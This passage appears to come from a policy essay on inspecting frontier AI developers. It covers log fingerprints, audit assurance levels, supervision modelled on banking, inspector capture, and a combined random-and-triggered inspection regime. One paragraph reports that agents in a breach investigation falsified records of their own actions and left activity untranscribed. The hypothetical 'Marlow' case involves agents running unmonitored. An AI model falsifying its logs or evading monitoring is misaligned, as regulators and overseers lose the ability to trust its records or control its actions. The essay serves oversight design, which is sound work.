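The 300-record calculation holds only if the developer can't edit the list before the draw. Nuclear inspectors dealt with this problem through the "mailbox" system that Boyer and colleagues describe. Every day, the plant operator records its stock and production on a tamper-resistant computer, before it knows whether inspectors will come to check. It must then keep the items on site for an agreed time in case they do.

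*Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse nuclear fuel plant in 1993. The company made daily declarations, and international inspectors arrived unannounced eight times. Because the company had declared every item before it knew of a visit, the inspectors could draw statistical conclusions about all the items, including those that came and went between visits.

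An AI developer could do the same without handing over its logs. Each night, its systems would compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's records and send it to the regulator. This short string of characters reveals nothing about the records, but it no longer matches them if anyone changes even one. The regulator would later choose the entries to examine and check that the day's records still matched the fingerprint. The developer would also have to keep the logs and model versions, perhaps for a year.

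Inspectors cannot use a fingerprint to detect a session that was never listed. In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. If 10% of a developer's sessions are missing, inspectors can no longer conclude from 300 clean records that the overall violation rate is below 1%. If every missing session was a violation, the rate could be almost 11%. Neither the agents nor the team under inspection should therefore control the systems that write the logs.

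Inspectors can also look for omissions by comparing the listed work with the computing time that the developer's cloud provider billed, or by checking whether a released model or incident they already know about appears on the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating part of a training run to check that it matches what the developer declared. Brundage and colleagues warn that accounting for computing power is technically difficult, and that auditors doing less thorough audits will have to rely on the company's own statements.

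### How much a clean result proves

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it:

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What a clean result can support | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | Practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
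| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | The auditor could repeat the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion between several parties |
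| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The company complied, even if it was trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the top two levels might be ready in 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

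When a regulator decides whom to suspect, a clean level 1 result should barely reduce its suspicion that a company is hiding something, because a company that hid it well would get the same result. Sampling 300 records from a list that inspectors have not checked is level 2. Protecting the list and checking it against computing use brings the result closer to level 3.

Findings from even a thorough inspection go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, so after a year, a finding about a developer's latest model may be three releases behind. Findings about who makes decisions and how staff escalate concerns last longer, so it makes sense to review a company's governance annually and its models and monitoring much more often.

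### Supervision without a fixed end

Wills argues that governments should supervise frontier developers much as they supervise banks. A law would forbid companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless they submitted to supervision. Officials would then receive regular reports, and could ask for more, interview employees at any level and observe internal meetings, even if they did not suspect a violation. They would have wide discretion over how to respond. They might start with informal advice, and later require changes, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

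The argument for this discretion is that detailed rules would soon be out of date, while supervisors could adjust their demands as they learned about the technology. Companies would also have a reason to be open, since cooperation could earn them lighter treatment. Wills concedes that companies may not know what they must do to comply, and that supervisors may take on problems that other regulators handle better. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of official discretion.

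Whether frontier AI passes this test is debatable. A sceptic could reply that compulsory private audits have not yet had a chance to work, since those in Illinois start only in 2028. But private auditors cannot compel a company to change anything, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that waiting also has drawbacks.

Michael Bennett, in a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a more intensive version called "dedicated continuous supervision". Officials would watch each company all the time instead of at fixed intervals, and for long enough to understand its particular systems and culture. Bennett treats an office inside the company as optional. In banking, this kind of supervision combines a steady flow of routine data with occasional deep examinations of a single subject. It is expensive, so it makes sense mainly where accidents could be very damaging and there are few firms to watch, both of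 which are true of frontier AI.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily committed to hosting independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic's commitment is to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and targeted investigations after serious incidents. A future regulator could learn a great deal from these arrangements, but a developer can withdraw its invitation to the evaluators.

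### Finding enough inspectors

The most practical objection to supervision is that governments lack the expertise for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this shortage as a reason to concentrate on the few large companies at the frontier, since rules covering many less advanced models would spread officials too thinly.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where failures could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were costly to check. In such industries, including aviation and medical devices, regulators could obtain information on demand, whereas regulators of accounting and power-grid cybersecurity could obtain it only if they suspected a problem. Stein and colleagues conclude that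 access can be limited to cases of suspicion once risks are better understood and audits are standardised, conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

A country like the United States would need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing, according to one study's estimate. Scaling the medical device regulator's staff to an AI industry then worth $25 billion gives 100 to 200 people, and scaling the aviation regulator's staff gives 600 to 900. These figures are rough, and the study describes how regimes work without measuring whether they work well. But even the lowest figure is almost three times the 36 people in the EU unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models.

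Governments could manage with fewer staff by leaving governance reviews and standard tests to private auditors under public oversight, as Stein and colleagues suggest, and keeping the sensitive work for officials. Governments will also need to pay for computing. In the Hugging Face investigation, using AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages cost roughly $400,000.

### Resident inspectors and capture

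The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. These inspectors can walk through the plant, watch a repair and see whether a valve is open. Bank examiners deal mostly with records and decisions, so they have less need to be in the building. British bank supervisors generally work from their own offices, while one of the main American agencies keeps staff inside the largest banks. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size for six AI developers would need 90 to 120 people.

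AI developers and banks both do mostly digital work, but the security case for on-site inspection is stronger for AI developers. If a regulator took away a copy of a model's weights, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. Inspectors working at the company could examine the weights on its own machines and leave with only their notes. Charnock and colleagues note that European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room at the bank and read-only access to its systems. Remote access exposes credentials that attackers could steal, though it may seem less intrusive.

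The longer inspectors stay, the greater the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the industry's interests over the public's. An inspector may hope for a job at the company, or may start to see things as the staff do after years beside them. AI developers can pay far more than governments, so both pressures could be strong. Capture is hard to measure because much of a supervisor's work is confidential and outsiders rarely learn what an inspector chose to overlook. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that a US agency that places examiners inside large banks could do more to address the risk.

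Inspectors can also miss problems without being captured. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had resident inspectors, but in 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics of bank supervision argued that officials had neglected dangers that arose between banks because they examined each bank separately. Regulators responded partly with "horizontal" examinations, which look at one subject across several firms.

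Horizontal examinations also make capture harder, because a lenient inspector's findings will stand out beside those of colleagues elsewhere. Wills's article lists other remedies, such as moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for one they supervised. Current American law bars certain senior bank examiners for only one year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Rotation means that each new inspector has to learn the company's systems again. A compulsory random sample offers some protection without this relearning, because a captured inspector could not choose to skip an awkward subject.

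### Building a combined regime

A legislature could combine these ideas in four steps. The numbers below are illustrative.

**Standing reports.** Each developer sends the regulator a quarterly report listing its internal models, what its agents can access, how many sessions its monitors covered, changes to its safeguards, and any incidents and near misses. It also sends the nightly fingerprints. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before starting a frontier training run, and this notice would give inspectors time to plan.

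Companies will worry about disclosing trade secrets. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests having an AI tool screen a developer's code, experiment logs and documents and report only apparent violations to human inspectors. Officials would see less secret material, but they would have to make sure the tool examined everything it should and that nobody had tricked it.

The law requires at least 12 unannounced visits a year to each developer, on dates drawn by lot, and a random sample of at least 300 records from each high-risk group. The number of visits is public, but the dates are secret. In the United States, such a law could also serve as the neutral plan that a judge needs to issue a warrant.

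Informed officials can choose whom to inspect better than a lottery does, as they did in Gujarat, so they should control most of the inspection time, with perhaps a quarter reserved for random inspections. If officials find no more problems in the inspections they choose than in the random ones, their information is probably worse than they think, or developers have learned what attracts their attention.

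Inspections also burden developers, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* warns that too many audits cause "assurance fatigue". The regulator can limit this by replacing scheduled visits with unscheduled ones instead of adding more visits. Boyer and colleagues proposed replacing monthly scheduled inspections at enrichment plants with random ones, which they expected to detect more kinds of cheating with little extra effort. An AI developer might then have only one scheduled inspection, an annual governance review.

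**Published triggers.** The regulator publishes a list of events that count as grounds for a deeper inspection:

- a serious incident or near miss
- an insider's report that names a date, document or system
- computing use that the declared work does not explain
- missing, late or altered records
- a large discrepancy between a published test result and an independent repetition of the test
- refusal of access without a good reason

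The last follows a practice in financial auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI: auditors should draw an adverse conclusion if they are refused access without adequate justification.

When one of these events occurs, officials must inspect within ten working days or record why they did not. Because the event itself triggers the inspection, the visit is less of an accusation.

A company may still fear that officials will use a minor problem as an excuse to search everything. To prevent this, the inspection covers only the subject of the trigger. Inspectors who come across something unrelated need a separate decision, with written reasons, before they search further. A dishonest company can also learn from published triggers what to avoid, so officials should keep the power to act on other specific grounds that they can explain to a court.

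**Escalation and return to normal.** After a serious finding, the regulator doubles the number of random visits and demands deeper access to the systems involved. It can restrict the activity if the developer doesn't fix the problem, or at once if the danger is immediate. The developer returns to the normal schedule after two clean quarters, so that an inspector's mistake doesn't count against it forever. A developer that promptly reports an accident should face a targeted inspection but not the extra visits, which would give it a reason to keep quiet.

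### One developer under three regimes

Suppose a developer called Marlow passes its annual inspection on 15 January. On 3 March, a team in a hurry exempts its hacking agents from monitoring for 60 days. Nobody outside the team notices, and Marlow deletes its logs after 90 days. On 10 August, a manager gives staff access to a new internal model without a required safety test. An engineer reports this to the regulator, with the date and the model's name.

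| Regime | Sixty days without monitoring | Skipped safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inspections only | Missed, because nobody reports it | Found in August |
| Annual inspection only | Missed, because monitoring is back on and the logs are gone | Found the next January at the earliest |
| Combined | About an 88% chance of a visit during the gap | Found in August |

The 88% is the chance that at least one of 12 random visits falls within the 60 days. If inspectors would recognise the gap on only half of such visits, the chance of catching it drops to about 64%. The standing reports provide a second way to catch the gap, because the number of sessions the agents ran would not match the number the monitors covered. Marlow would also have had to keep its logs for a year, so inspectors could still check what happened in March.

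Random sampling would probably have missed the skipped test. If Marlow's list had 2,000 required tests and inspectors drew 300, they would have had a 15% chance of picking that one. The engineer's report is far more effective, and the inspectors who follow it up know what should be in the file because they have already seen Marlow's ordinary test records.

The combined regime would still miss some violations. If Marlow's agents ran without monitoring for a single day, and nobody recorded or reported it, the chance that one of the 12 visits fell on that day would be about 3%. One day may be enough for an agent to break into another company's systems. The regulator should therefore require a check of such an agent's containment and monitoring before the developer gives it a route to the internet.
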